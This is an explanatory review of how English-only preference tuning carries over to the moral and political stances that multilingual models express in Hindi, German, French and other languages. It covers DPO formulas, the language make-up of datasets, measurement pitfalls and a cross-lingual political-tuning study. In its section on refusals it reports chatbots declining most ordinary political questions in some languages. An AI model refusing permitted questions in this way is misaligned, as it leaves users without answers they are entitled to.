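# How preference tuning in English affects the values language models express in other languages

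## Preference tuning and why most of it is in English

Preference tuning is one of the last steps in turning a language model into a chat assistant. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its first and longest training stage uses web pages, books and code in many languages, and teaches it to continue almost any text. In preference tuning, developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, record which response a person (or a model standing in for a person) chose, and adjust the network to make responses like the chosen ones more likely.

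Most of those pairs are in English, but users also ask about abortion, immigration and the care of ageing parents in languages such as Hindi, Polish and Swahili. Research has only partly answered whether tuning in English changes the moral, political and cultural stances in the responses they get, by how much, and which of the model's earlier values remain.

### One question through three stages

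Take a single value question: should the state expand welfare?

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, which includes people arguing both sides of an issue. The resulting base model may continue a question about welfare with a newspaper column, a forum argument or five more questions. The likely continuations can differ between languages, because what people have written about welfare in Hindi isn't a translation of what others have written in English.

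In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses, without comparing better and worse ones. The model learns to answer political questions the way the examples do, whether they summarize the arguments or favor a particular side.

Preference tuning starts with a model that can already give recognisable answers, and uses annotators' rankings of responses to train it further. Suppose one response recommends expanding welfare and the other declines to take a position. The model becomes more likely to give whichever kind of response annotators choose more often. But it can learn only from the differences between the two responses. If both take the same position on welfare and annotators choose the better organised one, the model learns to organise its answers better.

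There is good evidence that this limit matters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning. They used GPT-4o to label the models' answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Most of the change in the answers happened during SFT. After the smallest Llama was trained on the English part of WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the rise was complete within the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by one point and that of a supporting answer by 15.

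Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a popular English dataset, then changed the models' stances less. With DPO, a common method, neutral answers fell by 10 to 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems a little strong, since another method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They think the changes were small because the preferred and rejected responses in ordinary datasets express nearly the same values. When they built artificial pairs with a clear gap in values, preference tuning did reshape the stances. A small change in Hindi after ordinary English tuning may therefore mean only that there was little change in English to carry over.

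### The formulas

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out both the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and their own shortcut. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two responses, and r(x, A) for a score of how good A is as a response to x. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

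P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here exp is the exponential function and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Nobody can observe the scores, so developers train a reward model to supply them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number. If A is the response that the annotator preferred, the loss on that pair is

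reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

with log the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the reward model puts A far above B and grows when it has them in the wrong order. Training lowers the average over all pairs.

The language model itself then has to earn high scores without wandering too far from where it began. RLHF maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, y is its response, and π₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π produces, where π(y | x) is the probability that π gives to response y for prompt x. It is zero at the start of training and grows as π drifts from π₀. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Both averages are taken over the prompts in the training data, so when those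 prompts are in English, the penalty directly limits drift in English answers but not in Hindi ones.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this maximisation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO then weights each response by the difference between its reward and the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

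Direct preference optimization (DPO), the shortcut, drops the separate reward model. The model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each response the probability π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model:

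DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) )

Suppose, in an invented example, that x is the welfare question, A argues for expansion, B argues against it, and the annotators preferred A. The starting model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38, so it is about seven times as likely to write B. Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training steps, both responses have a log-probability of −39, so A has gained 1 and B has lost 1. With β = 0.5, the value Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) used in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, the expression in the brackets is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The pair's effect on each update has also fallen to about 54% of its initial strength, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that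 the model still ranks wrongly.

Every quantity in that calculation is the probability of a particular English text. Hindi can change only as a side effect.

### One network for many languages

The side effect is possible because a multilingual model processes all its languages with one network. Its tokenizer splits text in any script into tokens from a single vocabulary, and each token is converted to a list of numbers that passes through shared layers of parameters. A training step on an English pair therefore changes parameters that the model also uses for Hindi. If the parameters that shift the English answer towards welfare are also active when the model processes the question in Hindi, the Hindi answer shifts too. The Hindi answer does not shift if the change is instead in parameters that mainly handle English phrasing, or if the Hindi question produces a different internal pattern.

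The result may not fit any one of these outcomes exactly. The transfer ratio, which is the change in Hindi divided by the change in English, can range from zero to more than one. A gap between the two languages that existed before tuning can also remain afterward as a residual difference.

Preference tuning in English does improve general answer quality in other languages to some extent. Dang and colleagues tuned Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages that had been through SFT but no preference tuning, on 50,000 English prompts, and it improved in other languages as well. Tuning on five languages worked better than tuning on English alone. On languages absent from the preference data, the win rate against the original model was up to 54.9% with five languages, compared with 46.3% with English alone. The judge could call ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be a gain. Yang, Wu and colleagues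 (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found that an English-tuned Llama 3 8B ranked response pairs correctly 71% of the time in English but only 54 to 57% of the time in Spanish, Russian, German and French, where guessing gives 50%. Both results concern helpfulness, and a model can write better answers in Hindi without changing its stance on welfare.

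### How much of the data is English

Most open preference datasets are entirely in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general-purpose datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025, and seven of them, including UltraFeedback, are English only. The exceptions are Open Assistant, a volunteer project, and the new dataset that Wang's team built at NVIDIA. The multilingual part of the NVIDIA dataset has 8,063 of its 40,476 samples, or 19.9%. Chinese makes up 30% of that part, while Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170 samples. The 13 languages in the multilingual part do not include Hindi or Arabic.

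One of NVIDIA's quality rules is also relevant to values. Wang and colleagues discarded samples on which annotators still disagreed widely, because they thought such tasks were probably too subjective or someone had missed something. This rule is sensible for judging code or summaries, but it would also tend to remove the welfare question.

Public voting sites give a broader mix of languages. On Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language under 2%. In 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations collected between April and July, and reported that slightly more than half were in English (LMArena, 2025). *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) lists 126 languages in that release, with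 English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. The mix depends on who visits the site, so Polish can have twice the share of Chinese.

Many of the listed languages also have very little data. After Anugraha and colleagues filtered the arena votes for their training set, 20,440 examples remained. Klingon had one, and the 21 languages with the fewest digital resources had 33 in total.

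Even when preference votes are collected in many languages, the data used may be mostly English. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an analysis of flattery in preference data, reports that the Chatbot Arena examples it graded were effectively all in English. The Community Alignment dataset is an exception, with English making up 28.7% of the comparisons graded in the same analysis. Another exception is the French government's arena, which has gathered several hundred thousand prompts to make up for the shortage of French in LMSYS-Chat-1M. That large open set of chatbot conversations is only 1.5% French, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

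Cost explains much of the imbalance. Human annotation in many languages is slow and expensive, and Dang and colleagues describe high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages". Translating English pairs is cheap but leaves odd phrasing that can distort the comparison between the two responses. Developers also reuse existing English data. Two of the English-only sets in NVIDIA's comparison, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, recombine earlier collections. The imbalance carries over to reward models, and 13 of the 17 earlier reward and judge models that Anugraha and colleagues list were trained on a single language.

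### What developers disclose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reports that general English made up 81.99% of the comparisons in Meta's human preference data for Llama 3, and multilingual data made up 5.19%. The rest covered coding, reasoning and tool use. It would be useful to have the same figures from every developer.

A more recent open model shows why the language mix of one training stage is a poor guide to that of another. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss public model, lists an SFT mixture of about 4.2 million examples, with 34% in a multilingual category and another 23% in a regional one that includes Romansh and Swiss German. For the preference stage, the developers started with prompts from the existing OLMo 2 preference mix. They scored responses to uncontroversial prompts with an off-the-shelf reward model and handled controversial prompts separately, using a charter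 of Swiss values. The counts for this stage divide the prompts by controversy, which is useful for studying values but doesn't show how many prompts were in each language.

The companies behind the strongest closed models reveal far less. When California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a disclosure. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither company identified the specific datasets it had used, so outsiders cannot look up which languages those datasets contain. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces the entire passage on training data from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5. The passage mentions the public internet, third parties, users and human trainers, but does not mention any language.

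European law requires more disclosure, but a developer can comply fully without revealing the language of its preference data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment. However, they describe the languages of the training data overall, not by stage, and don't have to give the exact mix. A few hundred thousand preference pairs are a tiny share of data that includes trillions of tokens of web text, so the overall description doesn't show which languages those pairs are in.

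Compliance is uneven. Enforcement began in August 2026, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of these summaries, lists 80 of them and 46 models whose required summary could not be found. It gives Apertus's summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, compared with a C+ and a D+ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a C and a D+ for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a D+ on both for DeepSeek-V4.

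Open datasets and a two-year-old report by one company suggest that preference tuning for the leading closed models of late 2026 is mostly in English. This is a reasonable inference, but the developers can afford annotators in dozens of languages and may have hired them. Experiments on open models avoid this uncertainty because the researchers choose the tuning language.

### Measuring a value stance

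A value stance is the position a model consistently takes on a moral, political or cultural question, however the question is worded. Researchers look for it in several ways. They can give the model items from opinion surveys, with the original answer options, and compare its choices with those of people in different countries. They can use statements from voting-advice websites, where voters agree or disagree with short policy claims and are matched to parties. They can also use moral judgement datasets, in which the model is given an act or a dilemma and has to judge whether the act is acceptable or which option is better.

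The fourth way is to let the model write freely and have a judge model classify the result. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer was supporting, neutral or opposing, and the researchers averaged these over each topic to get the model's value on it. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

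Fixed options are inexpensive to use and easy to compare across languages, but they can force a choice that the model would never produce unprompted, and they hide hedging. Free writing shows the hedging, but the answers are then scored by a language model whose abilities are uneven across languages. If this judge misclassifies polite disagreement in Hindi as neutrality, the results will show a difference between Hindi and English that isn't in the answers, and checking its scores on English answers will not catch the error. Translation can distort the results of all four methods. For example, "welfare" is a loaded word in American English, so a translator who picks a neutral Hindi term changes the question.

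## What it means for a value change to carry over

Suppose researchers tune a model on English response pairs that favor a larger welfare state, and its Hindi answers also become more supportive of one. The Hindi answers may have shifted by the same amount as the English answers, or the answers in both languages may now express the same stance. Both can be true only if the English and Hindi answers expressed the same stance before tuning.

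Research on model values has no standard measure for either outcome. The definitions below are bookkeeping for comparing experiments, not established terms.

### Shift, transfer ratio and residual share

Let s be the model's stance score in a language before tuning and s′ its score afterward. Here the score is the average probability that an answer supports expanding welfare, from 0 to 1. For a language L:

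shift: d(L) = s′(L) − s(L)

transfer ratio: T(L) = d(L) / d(English)

residual share: R(L) = (s′(L) − s′(English)) / (s(L) − s(English))

A transfer ratio of 1 means L moved as far as English, 0 means it did not move, and a negative ratio means it moved in the opposite direction. Transfer is even when the ratio is close to 1 in every test language. The residual share is the gap between L and English after tuning divided by the gap before tuning. A share of 1 means the whole gap remains, 0 means it has closed, and a negative share means it has reversed. Two languages converge when the gap between them shrinks, whichever moved further.

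In this invented example, English tuning raises the English score from 0.30 to 0.70:

| Language | Before | After | Shift | Transfer ratio | Gap before | Gap after | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 | – | – | – |
| German | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.5 |

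The German score moves as far as the English score and stays 0.05 above it. The Hindi score moves half as far and ends equal to the English score. The Bengali score starts equal to the Hindi score but moves only a quarter as far as the English score, so it goes from more supportive than English to less supportive.

A little algebra shows why. Write g for the starting gap, s(L) − s(English). The gap after tuning is g + d(L) − d(English), and dividing by g gives

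R(L) = 1 − (1 − T(L)) · d(English) / g

When T(L) is 1, the last term is zero and the residual share is 1, however large the starting gap was. Perfectly even transfer therefore preserves every difference that existed before tuning. If a model's stances differed between two languages before tuning and are identical afterward, the transfer was uneven.

Weak transfer doesn't always bring languages together, though. It does for Hindi because Hindi starts on the side English moves towards. If English moves from 0.30 to 0.70, a language that starts at 0.10 and moves half as far ends at 0.30, and its gap to English doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. To catch up, it would have to move 1.5 times as far as English.

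*PolyFact* (2026), a study of factual recall, reports that after a model was tuned in seven languages, its accuracy in ten others rose 70% as much as in those seven. The gains were largest in the languages where the model had been weakest, so the gap between its best and worst languages narrowed. But a contested political question, unlike a factual one, has no right answer for the model to get closer to in its weaker languages.

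These numbers don't show whether a model should express the same values in every language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), a study of moral verdicts in English and Chinese, treats consistency as a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation as the goal in others.

### Points, proportions and ceilings

The transfer ratio compares shifts in points. Its closest published precedent compares proportions, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English mathematics problems. Its test accuracy rose by 4.4 points in English and by an average of 3.2 points in ten other languages, a ratio of 0.73. Their main index, which first divides each gain by the starting accuracy, gives 1.16.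 Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement instead gives 0.40. In Swahili, for example, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 19.4%, which is about a third of the English gain in points but about a third more than the English gain relative to starting accuracy.

Points are the better default for stances because the choice of which side of a question counts as high is arbitrary. Suppose there are no neutral answers, so opposition is 1 minus support. In the worked example, support grows by 133% in English and 40% in Hindi, a Hindi-to-English ratio of 0.30. Opposition falls by 57% in English and 40% in Hindi, a ratio of 0.70. The ratio in points is 0.5 whether we measure support or opposition.

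However, measuring change in points is also misleading when a language starts near the top of the scale. A language that starts at 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10, so its ratio cannot exceed 0.25 even if every answer becomes supportive. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. Four of the models always gave the highest possible score for how justifiable homosexuality is, so tuning towards acceptance could not have raised their scores on that question.

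One remedy is to compare log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), which stretch the scale near its ends. The English move from 0.30 to 0.70 is a change of 1.69 in log-odds. The same log-odds change takes a language that starts at 0.90 to 0.98, so the ratio of its change to the English change is 1 in log-odds and 0.2 in points. If the two ratios differ this much, researchers should report both, and preferably add questions on which no language starts near either end of the scale.

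Both ratios also become useless when the denominator is close to zero. If ordinary preference tuning moves English by only 0.02, a ratio of 3 in Hindi may be just noise. The residual share has the same weakness when languages start with nearly the same values, so the raw shifts should be reported alongside the ratios.

### Cases where the scores mislead

#### The model answers in the wrong language

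A model may answer a Hindi question in English. Suppose that after tuning, the answers written in Hindi still average 0.50, but half of the answers to Hindi questions are now in English and average 0.70. The overall score is then 0.60 and the transfer ratio is 0.25, although the answers written in Hindi are no more supportive than before.

The language a model writes in does seem to affect its moral judgments. Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, and instructed them to reason in one language or the other. On 847 dilemmas from Reddit, switching the reasoning language changed the share in which a model blamed the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while switching the language of the dilemma changed it by 3.5. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to.

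Language consistency also varies between closely related models. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) measured the share of responses in which every line was in the right language. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. Researchers need to count switched answers before and after preference tuning because tuning can lower consistency, as *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) observed. Leaving out switched answers gives a cleaner measure of the Hindi text, but Hindi-speaking users still receive those answers, so the score is worth reporting both with and without them.

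#### Refusals look like agreement

Suppose a model scores 0.30 in English and 0.70 in Hindi before tuning, and afterward refuses to answer any question in either language. If researchers score a refusal as 0.5, the gap disappears and the model appears to express the same values in both languages, even though it no longer expresses a stance in either.

Discarding refusals causes a different error, because models don't refuse at random. *Clash of Languages* (2026) verified 790 refusals by hand across 11 models, about 1% of responses. The models declined to take the "con" side of an issue 2.86 times as often as the "pro" side. Refusals were far more common in other studies, and their rate depended on the language or the amount of context in the prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90%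 of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini refused 98% of brief German prompts about Swiss referendums but only 13% when the prompts gave full context.

Refusals can even be mistaken for stable answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under all 30 versions of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompt. A program that recorded these refusals as zero variation would list them as the model's most reliable answers.

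Timoneda avoids the problem by treating refusal as a separate outcome and counting answers that take no position as refusals. A study of transfer can do this by reporting, for each language, the shares of answers that support, oppose or take no position. Researchers can then put limits on the stance score. If a model refuses 40% of Hindi questions and supports expansion in 60% of the rest, its score would be between 0.36 and 0.76 if it answered every question. That range is too wide to distinguish Hindi from English in the worked example.

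Fixed answer options can hide a lot of hedging. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their values and included "equal preference" and "depends" among the options. Together, these made up between 48% and 100% of each model's answers.

#### There is no usable "before"

Studies of how tuning changes pretrained values naturally start with the base model, but base models don't reliably answer questions. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to each prompt to elicit an answer. This is reasonable, but the results then depend partly on the cue. When Yang and colleagues compared prompt templates for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its mathematics accuracy in Japanese was 15.2% with one template and 27.8% with another. A shift in stance calculated from a baseline using either template would include a large effect of the template.

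If no template produces interpretable answers, the base model has no measurable stance, and the cell is better left empty than filled with 0.5. Researchers can instead use the model after SFT as the baseline. The transfer ratio then correctly describes the preference stage, but the residual share covers only differences that remained after SFT, so it can't show how much of the pretrained gap remains.

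#### The model misreads the question

A model's unusual answer in Hindi may reflect unusual values or a poor grasp of Hindi. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on moral dilemmas with judgments collected from speakers of each language. The average F1 score, which measures agreement with those judgments and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The dilemmas were not translations, so Farid and colleagues rule out translation as the main explanation for the gap, but the models' weaker ability in Arabic and Hindi could still explain it.

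Some of their other results do look like failures at the task. On a translated set of questions about duties, Gemma 4 26B scored 0.94 in English, 0.11 in Arabic and 0.13 in Hindi. Guessing would do better than 0.11 on a yes-or-no judgment. Yet on questions about justice, it scored 0.87 in Arabic and 0.88 in Hindi, so it can evidently read both languages. A problem with the instructions or the answer format seems a more likely cause than a reversal of the model's moral views on duty.

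Misreading can also produce false transfer. If tuning makes a model better at following Hindi instructions, its Hindi score may move from near-random towards the English score without any change in values. Factual questions about each dilemma and reversed statements would both help to detect this. A model that agrees both that the state should expand welfare and that it should not has no stance to measure. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for it in English, German and Polish. The effect can be large, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which it reached 1.5 points on a personality questionnaire.

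### What a sound experiment needs

Measuring whether a value change carries over requires at least one score before tuning and one after it in every language. Scores taken only after tuning could be 0.70 in both Hindi and English even if one score had moved twice as far as the other.

The experiment also needs a control model, tuned on the same amount of English data in the same format but without a consistent stance on the question. Ordinary English data can change stances too, as WildChat did when it made neutral answers on immigration more common. If the control moves English from 0.30 to 0.34 and Hindi from 0.50 to 0.58, the welfare data accounts for a shift of 0.36 in English and 0.12 in Hindi, and the transfer ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

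Another run should use the same pairs translated into a different language, to test whether English has a special influence or whether tuning in any language spreads to the others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) is a good model for this design, although it concerns reasoning puzzles. It tests the effect of training in each of eleven languages on performance in all eleven, and English was often not the best language to train in. For Qwen3-8B, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) hints that values can also spread from a language other than English. It derived "value vectors" from Chinese text and added them to a model's internal activations, which raised scores for Chinese social values in five other languages too. Because this method steers a model while it runs and involves no preference tuning, the result shows only that languages share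 some of the relevant mechanisms.

Each question then needs several wordings. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the variation within a model, from random sampling and from rewording the prompt, with the variation between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation from sampling + variation from wording) / variation between models

All three are standard deviations. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). In those cases, a single run of the survey could not reliably distinguish the model from the average model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality differed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. All of these prompts were in English, so translation would add more variation. In a transfer experiment, the signal in the denominator would be the shift from before tuning to after, which may be much smaller than the differences between models. Using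 the same wordings before and after tuning helps because some of their effects cancel.

How researchers collect and score answers also affects the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey in three languages and found that the results depended on whether models reasoned before answering and on whether the researcher took the most likely answer or sampled. Libovický recommends letting models reason and taking dozens of samples. *Clash of Languages* repeated its analysis with three text-embedding models and three scoring methods. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.81 or higher, which suggests they were fairly robust to these choices.

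### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

A significance test estimates how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A non-significant result can mean the difference is tiny, or the experiment was too small or too noisy to find a large one. For example, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found no significant correlation between the German–French gaps in models' answers on 48 Swiss votes and the gaps between the cantons' actual results. But with 48 votes, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 was about 55%.

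A non-significant difference between languages is not by itself evidence either that values transfer or that they are inconsistent. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, base part of their case for transfer on such differences. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that most of its comparisons between languages were not significant, but takes this as evidence of inconsistency.

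To show that two things are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than this margin in either direction. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margins. In drug testing, the ratio between two drugs must by convention stay between 0.80 and 1.25. Research on model values has no such convention, so researchers have to justify their own margins, preferably before they see the data.

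Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the welfare score moved 0.03 further in English than in Hindi. With a standard error of 0.04, the 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.10, and the result is inconclusive because it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. With a standard error of 0.01, the interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.046, so the difference is statistically detectable but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found this second pattern in four of the 12 models it tested for equivalence. Their scores differed detectably between the languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, within its margin of 10.

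Precision of this kind takes a lot of questions, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that an equivalence claim comes with a sample-size requirement. If the difference between the two shifts has a standard deviation of 0.4 from question to question, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.04, and it takes 1,600 to reach 0.01. With 50 questions, the number Bhatia and colleagues used per topic, the interval would extend 0.09 on each side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a margin of 0.05. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of flattery in models, had enough data with 196 free-form items to confirm that an effect on Qwen3-4B was within 4.5 points of zero. Its multiple-choice test of the same model had fewer items and was inconclusive even with a margin of 15.2 points.

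Researchers also have to choose which difference to test. Comparing the shifts tests whether transfer was even, while comparing the final scores tests whether the languages now agree. In the worked example, with precise enough data and a margin of 0.03, German would pass only the first test and Hindi only the second.

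## Training a stance in English and testing it in other languages

The most direct way to measure transfer is to tune a model towards a known stance in English and then ask it the same questions in other languages. Weeber and colleagues did this with left- and right-wing political opinions, and their two models shifted by about the same amount in all five languages tested, all of them Western European. Transfer has been less even in experiments with other values, languages and kinds of training, and nobody seems to have run the same test with a political stance tuned in Hindi or Arabic.

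### A left or right turn in five languages

Weeber and colleagues, who published their study at the EACL conference in March 2026, wanted to find out whether a multilingual model has one set of political opinions that it expresses in every language or separate opinions for each language. If an existing model's answers differ between languages, its opinions are separate, but if they match, the opinions could be shared or could just happen to coincide. Tuning the model in English should distinguish these two cases, because shared opinions would change in every language and separate ones only in English.

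The test used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The model had to agree or disagree with each one. The statements cover eight policy issues, and the number per issue ranges from 16 (restricting migration) to 55 (liberal economic policy).

Many models don't have stable enough opinions to measure, so the researchers first screened 15 chat models. They put every statement in 72 wordings, combining paraphrases, a negation and an opposite version with different prompt templates and both orders of the answer options. They sampled 30 answers per wording, or 516,240 per model and language. A model with a real opinion should give the same answer when the statement is paraphrased and the opposite answer when it is negated. Only six models passed at least half of the robustness tests on average: Phi 3.5 (3B), Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B,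 Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half is a modest threshold, since a model answering at random would give the same answer in both option orders 50% of the time.

Before any political tuning, these models mostly leaned left, and their overall lean did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. However, all six were chat models, because base models didn't follow the answer format, so earlier tuning may already have made their answers more similar across languages. The similarity may also not hold for a wider set of languages. *Clash of Languages*, which covers 16, found that the position a model treats as neutral changed with the language of the prompt. But no language leaned consistently in one direction, and the gap between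 two languages could narrow or reverse from one topic to the next.

Weeber and colleagues built their tuning data from election manifestos originally written in English, from seven countries including the United States, South Africa and Ireland. They drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and turned each into two requests to agree or disagree, one for each order of the answer options. This gave 20,000 examples for each of two datasets. In the left-wing dataset, the preferred response agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-wing dataset reversed these preferences.

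The preferred response agrees as often as it disagrees, so a model can't do well by agreeing with everything. The two datasets have the same format, so comparing the left-tuned model with the right-tuned one removes most of the effects of format and extra English training, much as a control model would.

The researchers then applied DPO to Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. On most issues, both models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. Right-wing tuning had a much stronger effect because the models already leaned left and had less room to move left. After tuning, Phi 3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. Llama 3.1 8B differed significantly between languages only on expanding the welfare state, and only after right-wing tuning.

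Most people don't use a chatbot by asking it to agree or disagree with statements, so the researchers also had the models write short opinionated texts. The prompts covered 12 contrasts, such as privatization versus public ownership, and Llama 3.1 70B rated the stance of each text. The left-tuned models wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-tuned models the least, although nearly all of them still leaned left. The tuning therefore changed more than the choice between two answer words. But the researchers aggregated the ratings by model, so this check doesn't provide evidence that the change carried over to other languages.

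### How even the shift was

The French and German positions moved substantially after training in English, which rules out fully separate opinions for each language in these two models. The evidence that all five languages moved equally is weaker.

The evidence that a model's positions are similar across the five languages comes partly from non-significant Kruskal–Wallis tests, which check whether several groups of scores could come from the same distribution. Here, each group was the model's positions on an issue's statements in one language, and some issues have very few statements. Suppose positions vary from statement to statement with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 16 statements, two languages would have to differ by roughly 0.35, about a sixth of the scale, before the difference became significant. The test also treats the languages as unrelated samples,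 although every statement appears in all five. Comparing each statement with its own translations would be more sensitive. Llama did show a significant difference on the welfare state, which has 38 statements, more than most issues. Differences of a similar size may have gone undetected on issues with fewer statements.

Tuning also reduced the share of valid answers, meaning those that clearly agreed or disagreed:

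| Language | Valid before tuning | Valid after tuning | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% | 3.1 |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% | 5.8 |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% | 7.1 |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% | 10.8 |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% | 11.6 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the first averages six models and the second averages the four tuned versions of two models, but the fall was smallest in English and more than three times as large in French. Weeber and colleagues suggest refusals, mixed answers or a tendency to reply in English as possible causes. The French results omit more than an eighth of the answers, so if a model agreed with a statement in 60% of its valid French answers, its rate over all answers could be anywhere from 52% to 65%.

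The choice of languages probably made the stance more likely to transfer equally to all of them. All five have plenty of pretraining text and come from countries with broadly similar politics. The researchers had good reasons for the choice, since statements written for European voters may make little sense elsewhere and some of their models only support these languages. They expect a language with less pretraining data to be *less* likely to differ from English. The opposite is also plausible, because English tuning might not carry over to a language that the model handles poorly.

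### Does English have a special role?

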